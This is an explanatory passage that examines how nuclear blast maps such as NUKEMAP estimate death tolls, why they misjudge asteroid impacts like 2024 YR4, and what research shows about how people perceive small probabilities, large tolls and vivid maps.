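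Her toll is close to OTA's 220,000 for Detroit, although the Detroit bomb had 67 times the yield. The cities differ, and so do the assumptions. Taylor assumes an explosion on a working morning and includes burns and radiation in her count, while OTA assumes an explosion at night and bases its main table on pressure alone. Differences like these can outweigh a large difference in yield when readers compare tolls from separate studies.

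Radiation deaths also depend on age. OTA assumed that a dose of 450 rem gives anyone an even chance of death, but Taylor's review of earlier research lists separate lethal doses for different age groups. Children and old people generally die at lower doses than healthy adults, so a single threshold based on adults will undercount deaths in a district with many schools or care homes. NUKEMAP's casualty model has no radiation threshold.

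Official bodies are reviewing the science, though mostly on a larger scale than one city. In the National Academies study that Daniel describes, the committee traced a war's environmental effects from changes in temperature, sunlight and rain to their consequences for ecosystems and societies. It urged US agencies to coordinate their work on new models. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, the committee thought it extremely hard to predict the outcome of any given war with much confidence. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a 21-member scientific panel to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war. Its report is due in 2027.

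### The largest bomb over London

In 2022 a British newspaper published a map of what the largest bomb ever built would do to London, with an estimate of 5.7 million dead. The Soviet Union tested that bomb once, in 1961, at 50 Mt, and no country has one in service.

Most of the newspaper's figure comes from the choice of bomb. Detonated at the height that makes its 5 psi ring widest, a 50 Mt bomb would have a ring with a radius of about 26 km, enclosing some 2,100 square kilometres, more than the area of Greater London. A 500 kt warhead, one of the modern yields Rodriguez used, would have a 5 psi ring with a radius of about 5.6 km, enclosing 97 square kilometres. Inner London has roughly 11,000 residents per square kilometre, so by the 5 psi shortcut the smaller bomb would kill about a million people. That is less than a fifth of the newspaper's figure, and it may still be too high, since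 the shortcut overestimated the toll for Detroit.

A million deaths would still be one of the worst disasters in British history. But while nobody in London has much chance of surviving on one map, most Londoners live outside the ring on the other, and it matters whether they stay indoors and whether help can reach them.

Less obvious choices, such as the height and exact location of the explosion, also change the toll. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, exploding the Detroit bomb at 1.8 km instead of on the ground nearly doubled the deaths and removed any significant fallout. For a 25 Mt bomb, OTA found that moving the explosion 8 km north-west would increase casualties further. Newspapers that print one map seldom explain which of these settings they chose.

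Such coverage began soon after the site launched. Wellerstein told the journalist Charlie Warzel, in an interview carried by the History News Network, that British tabloids picked up the tool in 2012 and wrote "a terrible story" about it. The American tabloid *National Enquirer* ran its own NUKEMAP images during the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, when use of the site soared, and Wellerstein (2022) wondered whether this was the "most dubious media usage so far".

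*The Nuclear Sponge* (Winkie, Padilla and colleagues, 2026) mapped the fallout from an attack on American missile silos for *USA Today*. Silos are mostly far from large cities, and the danger in such an attack spreads long distances downwind. NUKEMAP's death toll leaves out fallout, so it would miss most of that danger.

### What NUKEMAP does convey

Wellerstein advises users to take the estimates "with a grain of salt" and describes them as some indication of how many people live reasonably near the explosion. That description is fair, since the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

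Even so, the estimate is good enough to correct the two mistakes he set out to address, that a nuclear weapon destroys everything and that it resembles an ordinary bomb. According to the Detroit table, a 1 Mt ground explosion would kill 220,000 people, but just over half the people within 12 km would escape injury from the blast.

The tool also shows how much nuclear weapons differ. The figures below use the 5 psi shortcut for airbursts over an imaginary city that has 5,000 people per square kilometre and extends as far as the ring.

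| Yield | Radius of the 5 psi ring | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tons (Davy Crockett) | 190 m | 600 |
| 15 kt (Hiroshima) | 1.7 km | 47,000 |
| 300 kt | 4.7 km | 350,000 |
| 1 Mt | 7.0 km | 770,000 |
| 50 Mt | 26 km | 10 million |

Errors in the population data largely cancel out when a user compares two bombs over the same city, since they affect both. Errors from fire and radiation do not, because the model leaves out most of the radiation deaths from the smallest weapons and may leave out most of the fire deaths from the largest. The Davy Crockett would probably kill more people than the table shows, because at that yield lethal radiation reaches well beyond the 5 psi ring. In a city that burned as Postol fears, the 1 Mt bomb would kill two or three times as many people as the table shows.

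## Nuclear blast maps applied to asteroids, volcanoes and accidental explosions

In February 2025 many writers described what the asteroid 2024 YR4 would do to a city. The astronomer Maggie Lieu (2025), in *Asteroid has a very small chance of hitting Earth in 2032*, put its energy at 7.8 Mt. She expected a hit on the centre of London to kill more than 2 million people and cause third-degree burns within a "thermal radiation radius" of 26 km.

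Lieu does not name the tool she used, but her figures fit a nuclear weapon. NUKEMAP uses the phrase "thermal radiation radius" for its burn rings. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a rule for how far a bomb causes third-degree burns:

distance in kilometres = (W ÷ 2.5)^0.41, with the yield W in kilotons

For 7,800 kt (7.8 Mt), the rule gives 27 km. The death toll also fits. The rings of the 1 Mt ground explosion in the Detroit study would be twice as wide at 7.8 Mt. With 11,000 people per square kilometre in inner London, about 4,300 in outer London and NUKEMAP's death rates, this gives about 1.9 million deaths, before counting commuters. Lieu almost certainly used a nuclear calculator, probably NUKEMAP set to a ground explosion.

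Other writers said where their method came from. Osinski, in the article on Western University's website, cited research on nuclear weapons for his figure of 50 square kilometres per megaton. An anonymous blog post, *Terrifying live map reveals exactly what will happen when the CITY-DESTROYING asteroid*, describes rings over British cities based on "nuclear explosion calculations". Its writer incorrectly calls 15 Mt a hundred times the Hiroshima yield; it is a thousand times.

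Lieu's figure of 7.8 Mt is also too low for an asteroid 100 metres across, the upper size she gives. In *Impact Risk Assessment*, Wheeler, Coates and colleagues estimated 25 Mt for an 82-metre asteroid invented for a planetary defence exercise. Energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so a 100-metre asteroid would release about 45 Mt at the same speed. Lieu's 7.8 Mt fits an asteroid of 55 to 60 metres, which is close to the actual size of 2024 YR4. Astronomers later measured it at 60 metres, according to *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025). By the same scaling, Osinski's 9 Mt is too low for a 90-metre asteroid.

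### The expected toll of 2024 YR4

London was never in danger from asteroid 2024 YR4. The risk corridor in the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) crossed the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia.

Multiplying 2 million deaths by the peak impact probability of 3.1 percent gives 62,000, but that is not the asteroid's expected death toll. The 3.1 percent is the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth, and the 2 million is the toll in a place the asteroid could not hit. Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2015), in *On the Influence of Impact Effect Modelling*, show what to multiply instead. They divide the map into small cells and add up the risk in each:

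expected deaths = Σ (chance of an impact in the cell × people exposed × share of them killed)

The chances for all the cells add up to the impact probability, and London's chance is zero. This example uses invented figures for a corridor that is mostly ocean.

| Where the asteroid falls | Share of possible impacts | Deaths there | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 70 percent | 0 | 0 |
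| Thinly populated land | 25 percent | 2,000 | 500 |
| Densely populated land | 4.9 percent | 100,000 | 4,900 |
| Centre of a very large city | 0.1 percent | 2 million | 2,000 |
| Average if it hits the Earth | | | 7,400 |

Multiplying 7,400 by 3.1 percent gives about 230 expected deaths, less than half a percent of 62,000. This is the expected toll of one possible impact on one day, not a yearly average.

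Wheeler and colleagues did this calculation in detail for their invented asteroid, which had a 19 percent chance of hitting the Earth. An impact would affect 26,000 people on average, so the expected number was about 5,000. For an earlier exercise, Wheeler (2025), in *Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*, reported a 1.6 percent chance of impact by a larger asteroid that would affect about 50,000 people on average, for an expected 800. If an impact by 2024 YR4 affected 26,000 people, its expected number would also have been about 800 when its chance of impact peaked. The real figure depends on its own impact corridor, which included crowded parts of South Asia. These numbers count all the people affected, not only those killed.

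The corridor's total population cannot replace this sum either, because a single impact could have harmed only the people near the point where it hit. Cuthbertson (2025), in *Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reported that more than 100 million people lived in the corridor.

### Height

NUKEMAP users choose the height of the explosion, but an asteroid explodes wherever the air breaks it up. Wheeler, Aftosmis and colleagues (2025) found in *Airburst & Blast Damage Risk Modeling Trends for the PDC25 Impact Scenario* that the damage is sensitive to that height. Dense, strong asteroids get closer to the ground before they explode. Those that burn away quickly, or that enter at a shallow angle and so pass through more air, explode higher up.

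Asteroid explosions, like bombs, do the most damage at a height that rises with their energy. For asteroids falling almost vertically, Wheeler and colleagues found that those under about 10 to 20 Mt exploded above that height, those of 50 to 100 Mt were likely to explode near it, and all those above about 250 Mt fell below it. A 50 Mt asteroid that exploded 7 km up did about as much damage as a 600 Mt one that hit the ground.

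2024 YR4, at about 8 Mt, would explode too high to produce the widest possible 5 psi ring, which a 7.8 Mt bomb would produce from a height of about 6 km. Wheeler and colleagues calculated that the 25 Mt asteroid in the newer exercise would explode mostly between 10 and 20 km up at steeper entry angles and between 15 and 30 km up at shallower ones.

*Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson, 2017) gives a formula for the pressure directly below an airburst. These are the formula's results for a 7.8 Mt airburst, with the share of people at that point who would die under NUKEMAP's assumptions.

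| Height of the explosion | Pressure directly below | Share killed there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 20 psi | 98 percent |
| 10 km | 6.6 psi | 50 percent |
| 15 km | 2.9 psi | 5 percent |
| 20 km | 1.8 psi | 0 |

For the same energy and city, the share of people killed at the worst-hit point ranges from almost all to none, depending on the height of the explosion. Lieu's figure of 2 million deaths would require something close to a ground explosion, but astronomers expected this asteroid to explode in the air.

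The experts journalists interviewed differed nearly as much. Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society said in The Journal's *A 'city-killer' asteroid has a 1 in 63 chance of hitting Earth* (2025) that the asteroid would basically wipe out the whole city if it came down over Paris, London or New York. Luca Conversi of the European Space Agency told Dazed (2025) that the shock wave could damage a small city.

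### Downward motion

A bomb releases its energy at one point while practically standing still, but an asteroid arrives at many kilometres a second and loses energy all along its path, so its shock wave starts out closer to a cylinder than a sphere. *Physics of Meteor Generated Shock Waves in the Earth's Atmosphere*, a review by Silber, Boslough and colleagues (2018), concentrates on these cylindrical waves and describes research on them as sparse.

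Boslough's simulations indicated that an asteroid's motion can make the damage worse, because the cloud of hot gas keeps moving downwards after the asteroid explodes. Boslough and David Crawford of Sandia National Laboratories concluded in 2008 that an asteroid of only 3 to 5 Mt could have flattened the forest at Tunguska. Earlier estimates of 10 to 20 Mt came from treating the explosion as stationary.

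In 2017 Gareth Collins and colleagues at Imperial College London compared the stationary model with two more realistic ones. In the first, the exploding asteroid was still moving downwards, and the pressure near the point below was about twice that of the stationary explosion. In the second, the asteroid released its energy gradually along its path, and the pressure there was about half. At distances beyond three times the height of the explosion, all three models gave roughly the same pressure. The team considered the stationary model good enough for estimating risk across many possible impacts.

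A factor-of-two difference in blast pressure can greatly change the death toll in a single city. In the table above, an explosion at 15 km produces 2.9 psi directly below it, where the death rate is 5 percent. Doubling the pressure to 5.8 psi raises that rate to 50 percent, and halving it to 1.5 psi lowers it to zero. A nuclear map can therefore overestimate or underestimate an asteroid's blast damage, even if the user enters the right height.

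### Heat and radiation

The nuclear comparison is most clearly wrong about heat. A nuclear airburst gives off about 35 percent of its energy as heat, according to *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects* (a chapter by Glasstone and Dolan). For asteroids, *Sensitivity Study of Impact Risk Model Results to Thermal Radiation Damage Model* (Coates, Stern and colleagues, 2023) uses a central value of 0.3 percent and a range from 0.01 to 1 percent.

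Their formula gives the radius *r* of a burn ring around an asteroid that hits the ground:

r = √(ηE ÷ 2πφ)

Here E is the energy, η is the share that becomes damaging heat, and φ is the heat per square metre needed to cause the burn, which rises slowly with E. For third-degree burns at 7.8 Mt, the central value of η gives a radius of about 5 km and the highest gives about 9 km. For these burns to reach Lieu's 26 km, the asteroid would have to give off nearly 8 percent of its energy as heat.

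An explosion in the air would burn fewer people still, because the heat would travel several kilometres to reach the ground. Wheeler and colleagues found third-degree burns in only 3 percent of simulated impacts by their 25 Mt asteroid, and the burns never extended beyond 15 km.

The range of 0.01 to 1 percent may be too low. A Russian model that Coates and colleagues tested implies about 4 percent for an asteroid 800 metres across. Even that share would give a burn radius of only 19 km at 7.8 Mt. The difference matters more for very large asteroids. With the Russian model, heat did damage further out than blast at every level of severity they tested.

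An asteroid produces no prompt radiation and no fallout. The astronomer Niall Smith said in BreakingNews.ie's *Explained* that it would have the energy of 500 nuclear bombs but leave no radiation behind. The lack of radiation hardly affects NUKEMAP's death toll, which leaves out fallout. It matters more after the explosion, because rescuers could enter the ruins at once and people downwind would not have to take shelter.

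### How people would die

NUKEMAP uses blast pressure as a proxy for all causes of death, with death rates that fit Hiroshima. Rumpf and colleagues separately estimated deaths from seven effects of an asteroid impact: wind, pressure, heat, cratering, earthquake shaking, falling debris and tsunami. In their case studies, wind, pressure and heat together did the most harm, except after deep-water impacts, where tsunamis did. Shallow water over a continental shelf gave coasts some protection.

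They found little existing research on deaths from several of these effects, so some of their estimates rest on assumptions. For wind, they compared the gust behind the shock wave with a tornado. In the weakest class of tornado, they assumed that flying objects would hit 1 percent of the people outdoors, or throw them against something solid, and that 2 percent of those would die. They estimated that 22 percent of humanity is outdoors or in vehicles at any moment, so the share killed is:

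0.22 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000044, or about 1 person in 23,000

The 22 percent used by Rumpf and colleagues is partly a guess. Surveys suggest that people in Western countries spend about 13 percent of their time unsheltered, and the researchers assumed twice that share for everyone else.

In the model by Rumpf and colleagues, pressure kills only by directly injuring the body, and half of the people exposed die at about 64 psi. NUKEMAP assumes that half die at 5 to 12 psi because it includes deaths from collapsing buildings. Rumpf and colleagues account for some of those deaths in their wind model instead. By their formula, 5 psi comes with a gust of about 73 metres a second, enough to knock down most of the walls of a family house.

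The method avoids counting anyone twice by multiplying the chances of surviving each effect. If wind kills 40 percent of people in a place, heat 30 percent and pressure 10 percent, the share who survive is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 38 percent. The death rate is therefore 62 percent, whereas adding the three rates would give 80 percent. The method assumes that the dangers are independent, but a solid wall protects against both heat and wind, so the true death rate would probably be somewhat lower.

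### Energy and deaths in six explosions

Past large explosions show that energy alone is a poor guide to deaths. The figures for Halifax, Beirut and Hunga Tonga are commonly cited estimates, and the lower energy figure for Tunguska comes from Boslough and Crawford.

| Explosion | Energy | Where it happened | Deaths | Deaths per kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunga Tonga volcano, 2022 | 4 Mt to over 60 Mt | Mostly submerged volcano, 65 km from Tonga's capital | About 6 | Under 0.01 |
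| Tunguska, 1908 | 3–20 Mt | 5–10 km above Siberian forest | 0–3 | Under 0.01 |
| Chelyabinsk, 2013 | 440–500 kt | 23–35 km up, near a large city | 0 | 0 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 12–18 kt | 600 m above a city centre | 70,000–140,000 | 4,000–12,000 |
| Halifax, 1917 | About 3 kt | Harbour beside a city | 1,800–2,000 | 600–700 |
| Beirut, 2020 | 0.5–1.1 kt | Port beside a city | About 220 | 200–440 |

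The three most powerful explosions killed fewer than ten people in total. The other three all happened in or beside cities, and their death tolls rose with energy, but much faster than energy alone would explain.

The Tonga eruption released its energy far from any town, and the tsunami did most of the harm, including two deaths in Peru. Many Tongans had run inland when they heard the explosions. A blast map centred on the volcano would leave out the tsunami and the coasts it hit.

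The Tunguska explosion flattened about 80 million trees over 2,000 square kilometres, according to The Journal. Dazed gave the area as 2,000 square miles, which is 2.6 times as large. Very few people lived there, so we can learn almost nothing about the asteroid's destructive power from the low death toll.

Many people were below the Chelyabinsk explosion, but its height saved them. By the cube-root rule, 440 kt exploding at 23 km produces the same pressures on the ground as the Hiroshima bomb would if it exploded 7.5 km up, more than twelve times its actual height. Smith told BreakingNews.ie that the blast still broke windows in about 7,000 buildings. Nobody had warned the people inside, and the flash came well before the blast wave, which gave them time to go to the window. Advice to stay away from the glass would probably have prevented many of the injuries.

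The same thing happened at Halifax, Canada, in December 1917. A French ship loaded with explosives caught fire after a collision in the harbour and blew up about 20 minutes later. Many people were watching the fire from their windows, and the explosion injured about 9,000 people, many of them in the eyes.

A calculation based on Hiroshima would have greatly overestimated the deaths in Halifax. A 3 kt explosion damages about a third of the area that a 15 kt explosion does, so at Hiroshima's population density and death rates it would have killed around 47,000 people, most of the city's population. Fewer people died partly because some of the blast area was over water and a hill sheltered the southern districts. Chemical explosives also produce no nuclear radiation and much less heat than a nuclear bomb, and radiation and heat were two of the main causes of death at Hiroshima. Fires from overturned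 stoves did spread through the wooden houses near the harbour.

Hiroshima's death rates would give between 15,000 and 25,000 deaths for the explosion of ammonium nitrate in a warehouse at Beirut's port. But it happened early in the evening, when many of the port's workers had gone home. Again, much of the blast went out over the sea, and a row of large grain silos absorbed some of the rest. Most of the concrete apartment blocks nearby lost their windows and inner walls but stayed standing.

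### Calculators for asteroids

The best-known public calculator is the Earth Impact Effects Program, a website that Collins helped to write. The user enters an asteroid's size, density, speed and angle, and the program calculates the effects at a chosen distance. Rumpf and colleagues used it to check their own software. For a dense asteroid 50 metres across, arriving at 22 km a second and 55 degrees, it gives an explosion of about 11 Mt at a height of 5.1 km. Two kilometres away, the pressure would reach 25 psi, enough to destroy almost any building.

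The program gives one answer for each set of inputs, and it estimates the asteroid's strength from its density. When Wheeler and colleagues varied strength and density at random, their larger asteroid exploded anywhere from 8 to 35 km up. By the 2017 formula, an 11 Mt explosion at 15 km would produce only about 3.5 psi at the same point. Someone who enters the most likely value for every property can therefore get a result far from the typical outcome, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

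Asteroid Launcher, a web app by the programmer Neal Agarwal, adds a death toll. Earnshaw (2025), in *Devastating impact asteroid would have on 'pinpointed locations' if it strikes Earth*, used it to drop 2024 YR4 on Mumbai, which at least lay near the risk corridor. The app gave an energy of 2 Mt and these deaths:

| Cause | Deaths in Mumbai |
|---|---|
| Vaporised on impact | 7,688 |
| Shock wave | 108,503 |
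| Wind | 442,523 |

The total of about 559,000 depends on the asteroid reaching the ground and digging a crater almost a kilometre wide, which astronomers did not expect. For a fall in the sea, the same app gave waves up to 88 metres high. *Will That Asteroid Strike Earth* (2025) reports Wheeler's view that a 130-foot (40-metre) rock exploding over the ocean would be unlikely to cause a significant tsunami.

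Bored Reading's *What If Asteroid 2024 YR4 Hit Your Town?* (2025) used the app on Manhattan and reported 3,671,280 deaths from a fireball almost a mile wide. A circle that size covers about 2 square kilometres, and all of Manhattan has about 1.6 million residents. The toll must therefore include people killed by heat far beyond the fireball, and it depends on the share of energy the app turns into heat. Nobody knows that share to within a factor of ten, so reporting the toll to seven digits is unjustified.

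NASA's maps show uncertainty more explicitly. Wheeler's group simulates millions of possible impacts along the corridor and maps the range of results. For the 25 Mt asteroid, half of the simulated impacts affected nobody, 25 percent affected more than 10,000 people, and 0.3 percent affected more than a million.

The maps also show how much a nuclear map would overstate the blast from a typical impact. By the cube-root rule, a 25 Mt bomb exploding at the height that makes its 5 psi ring widest would produce a ring about 20 km in radius. In the simulations, even 4 psi reached that far in only 3.4 percent of impacts, and in about 30 percent the pressure at the ground never reached 4 psi.

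In NASA's model, Wheeler and colleagues still take blast distances from nuclear test data for energies below 5 Mt. They use asteroid simulations above 250 Mt and blend the two in between, so the estimate for an 8 Mt asteroid relies mostly on nuclear data. They warn that treating the explosion as a single point does not fully capture how an asteroid releases energy along its path, and they are developing better blast models from detailed simulations. In practice, their model differs from NUKEMAP by applying the nuclear data at the heights where asteroids explode.

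NASA's results also need converting before they can be compared with a death toll, because they count 10 percent of people exposed to 1 to 2 psi as affected, and 30 percent at 2 to 4 psi. NUKEMAP assumes death rates of 0 and 5 percent at those pressures. For the median damage distances of the 25 Mt asteroid over an evenly populated area, NUKEMAP's rates give at most about a third as many deaths as NASA's count of affected people. By that rough conversion, an average of 26,000 people affected means fewer than 9,000 deaths per impact.

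The shaded strip on one of these maps covers everywhere damage could reach, excluding the largest 5 percent of damage sizes. For the hypothetical asteroid, the strip crosses the United States, Canada, France, Italy, Greece and Turkey. A single impact would damage one patch of the strip, usually 35 to 50 km in radius, and most of that patch would have broken windows and damaged buildings rather than flattened ones.

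## How people read small probabilities, large tolls and maps

Readers of a news story about an asteroid or a nuclear attack have to make sense of a tiny probability, an enormous death toll and often a line on a map. Researchers have tested how well people do this, usually in studies about chemical plants, refugee camps, floods and hurricanes, and less often in studies about nuclear weapons.

### Small probabilities

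Few people can tell whether a risk of one in a million is large or small unless they have something to compare it with. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) described a chemical plant to volunteers and told them the annual probability that an accident there would kill someone. Some read 1 in 100,000 and others 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant about equally safe, although one risk was a hundred times the other. They told the plants apart only when the researchers added fairly detailed descriptions of other dangers with known probabilities, such as fatal car accidents.

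Kunreuther and colleagues explain this by "evaluability", an idea from the psychologist Christopher Hsee that some quantities are hard to judge alone but easy to judge when compared. Anyone shown the numbers for both plants at once would see which was safer, but newspaper readers usually get only one number.

Changing the period also changes the reaction. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, ran three studies on flooding. In two of them, people who read about the risk over a long period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than people who read about the risk for one year. The risk was the same. A flood with a 1 percent chance each year has a 26 percent chance of happening at least once in 30 years:

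1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had found something similar with seat belts in 1978. They told some people that about one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a death, and others that the chance of dying over a lifetime of 40,000 trips is about 1 in 100. Ten percent of the first group said they would wear a seat belt more often, compared with 39 percent of the second. These answers are weak evidence of what people would actually do, but the difference between the groups is large.

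Both versions are equally honest. The lifetime figure suits a decision that lasts for decades, such as where to build a house. It would have misled someone deciding in March 2022 whether to leave London, because that decision depended on the risk over the next month.

Stating a risk over a long period may work because many people treat a small enough probability as zero. *High Stakes Decision Making*, a review by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues of research on rare and costly events, describes people who will pay nothing to insure against an unlikely loss. In a 1993 experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, volunteers bid for insurance against losing money. When the loss had a 1 percent chance, some bid nothing and others bid several times the expected loss, so almost nobody bid close to the average. A story about a 1 percent chance of disaster may likewise leave some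 readers indifferent and others badly frightened, and a survey that reports only the average level of worry would not show this difference.

### Large tolls

The best-known experiments on large numbers of deaths concern lives saved. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 54 students to act as officials of a small country choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students first compared each water programme with a transport or employment programme at home, and they favoured the water programme more when the camp was small. When asked directly at the end, 44 percent said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent chose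 the larger.

In their second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. On a scale from 0 to 8, they gave the plane 6.5 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones. They would have sent it to a small camp 93 percent of the time and to a large one 59 percent. These results exclude students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in small camps.

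The researchers call this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the senses. A candle makes a visible difference in a dark room but not in daylight, and 4,500 lives seem to matter less against a background of 250,000. The second study's result may have a simpler explanation. On each page, students saw what share of a camp's need the plane would meet, which was 45 percent in a small camp and 2 percent in a large one. The number of lives appeared only in the introduction. Students who judged by that percentage would have favoured small camps even without psychophysical numbing.

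The third study supports that reading. It asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two thirds demanded more when the disease killed more people. Their median answers were:

| Deaths from the disease each year | Lives the treatment must save | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60 percent |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38 percent |
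| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34 percent |

Another 28 percent asked for the same number whatever the disease, and their median answer was only 100 lives. The researchers then showed the students all three treatments on one page, with the number of lives each would save. Most now chose the one that saved the most people. Only 16 percent ranked the treatments by the proportion of patients saved.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to repeat the first two studies in five new experiments with 4,799 British and American participants. The plane study replicated both times. The study with the domestic programmes failed to replicate all three times, and in each case the participants preferred to save lives in the larger camp. The new samples were much larger than the original 54 students, so the later result deserves more trust. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' effect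 is real for some ways of asking the question, but it is not a general law about how people value lives.

People also become less sensitive to each additional death as a death toll grows, much as they do with lives saved. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a study by Craig Summers and others in which the perceived size of a war grew in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. A war with nine times as many deaths would then seem about twice as large, since 9^0.32 is 2.0. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.) When the same totals were given as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size was almost proportional to the numbers.

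Some analysts give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of deaths to a power above 1. An exponent of 0.32 instead gives each death less weight as the toll grows, so 100 million deaths seem only 83 times as bad as 100 deaths, although the toll is a million times larger. A hazard that kills 100 people every year has the same expected deaths as one that kills 100 million people once in a million years, but someone who judged tolls this way and handled probabilities perfectly would rate the second about 12,000 times lower.

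The psychologist Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, argues that experience explains why people's response to death tolls flattens as the tolls grow. People judge a toll by comparing it with others they remember. Most events in the news kill a few people and very few kill many thousands, so people remember many small tolls and almost no large ones. On this account, a toll of 20 seems clearly worse than a toll of 5, but people remember no tolls between 2 million and 5 million that would make one seem worse than the other. In 2009 Olivola and Namika Sagara tested the idea by showing participants different sets of death tolls, and the participants' later choices about risks to life changed as the idea predicted.

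### Killing 100,000 or 2 million

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 American adults a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Respondents chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear strike on a city. The strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in half of the surveys and 2 million in the other half. The number of American soldiers it would save varied from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention military deaths.

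Support rose with the military toll. For the smaller strike, it rose from 14 percent when the article gave no military toll to 50 percent when the toll was 40,000 soldiers. For the larger strike, it rose from 15 to 36 percent. Support for the two strikes was similar until the toll reached 8,000 soldiers.

Each survey had only 200 to 245 respondents, so at any one level a gap of several points could be chance. When most of the surveys are pooled, twenty times as many civilian deaths lowered support from 20.6 to 17.1 percent among Democrats and from 43.5 to 38.5 percent among Republicans.

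Numbness is only part of the explanation. Most respondents refused both strikes, and a person who would never use a nuclear weapon gives the same answer at 100,000 deaths as at 2 million. Those willing to consider a strike seem to have judged the toll by its ratio to the number of soldiers saved. One respondent called 2 million deaths too many to save 20,000 Americans but found a ratio of five to one "more acceptable to stomach".

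Later in the survey, Slovic and colleagues offered everyone both strikes. Support for using a nuclear weapon rose among people who had first seen only the larger strike, since a strike that killed 100,000 now looked like the moderate choice. Among people who had first seen only the smaller strike, support barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. The researchers had expected the larger strike to make the smaller one more popular in this group too, but it did not. About 12 percent of those who had chosen the smaller strike switched to the larger one, and 9 percent switched to the ground war.

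Comparing death tolls helps people see that one is twenty times another, but it can also make the lower toll easier to accept. This matters for blast maps because NUKEMAP is best at comparing bombs.

### Vivid images

A picture of a ruined city may make people forget how unlikely the event is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that when a danger arouses strong feelings, people focus on the outcome and largely ignore its probability. He called this probability neglect, and one of his examples was the rush for the antibiotic Cipro after the anthrax letters of 2001. He thought governments that respond to such fears would pass laws that the risks are too small to justify.

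Sunstein tested the argument by asking law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read that the risk was 1 in 100,000 and others that it was 1 in a million. Half of each group read a plain description of the cancer, and half read that it was gruesome and painful. With the plain description, the median offer was $100 for the higher risk and $25 for the lower. With the gruesome description, the median was $100 for both risks.

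The average offers rose with probability in both versions, so the neglect was partial. Even in the plain version, people offered only four times as much when the risk was ten times as high.

Sunstein also relied on a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Their volunteers would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that fear of the shock had made people less sensitive to its probability.

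Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov offered a different explanation in 2010. They argued that people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability, but not an electric shock, because it has no price. They found the same indifference to probability with outcomes that aroused little feeling, as long as the outcomes were not money. If they are right, people could neglect probability as readily when they read a death toll in plain type as when they see a photograph, and replacing a frightening map with a table would not prevent it.

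Images can raise people's sense of risk. In their third study, Keller and colleagues showed one group photographs of houses in a flooded region, and that group rated the risk of flooding higher than a control group did. Newswise reports an experiment on 143 people in which Emir Efendić found that participants' judgements of a risk were more closely tied to the cases they could recall than to their feelings about it. A map of a reader's own city in ruins could raise their sense of risk by frightening them or by giving them an example that comes easily to mind.

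Raising people's sense of risk is sometimes justified. In *Natural Hazards and Motivation for Mitigation Behavior*, Siegrist and Gutscher (2008) compared people who had suffered serious flood losses with people who had not been flooded. Those who had never been flooded strongly underestimated how bad a flood would make them feel. The researchers concluded that technical information alone will not persuade people to prepare. No one in London or Detroit has lived through a nuclear attack on their city, so residents probably underestimate how bad one would make them feel by at least as much.

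### Comparisons with other risks

Kunreuther and colleagues' experiments suggest comparing an unfamiliar risk with familiar ones, but people who have to explain risks to an angry public have been warned against doing so. In a 1988 manual for managers of American chemical plants, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic sorted 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks by how acceptable the public would find them.

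| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at two different times; the risk and a legal standard |
| 2 | The risk with and without a safety measure; the same risk in another place |
| 3 | The average risk and the risk at the worst time or place |
| 4 | The risk and its cost or benefit; other causes of the same illness |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks, such as smoking, driving or lightning |

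The ranking was based on experience and on research into what makes risks frightening. Its main idea is that people who did not choose to have a chemical plant nearby will resent being told that it is safer than smoking, which is a choice.

In 1990, Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the ranking by asking four very different groups of people to judge how acceptable each of the manual's 14 examples was. In each example, an imaginary manager explains the risk from a plant that uses ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the manual's ranking.

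That result undermines the ranking but does not prove that every comparison is acceptable. The people in the experiment were rating sentences about a plant they did not live near, and a manager speaking to a hall full of worried parents might get a different reaction. Acceptability also differs from understanding, since people may learn how large a risk is from a comparison that annoys them, or learn nothing from one they like.

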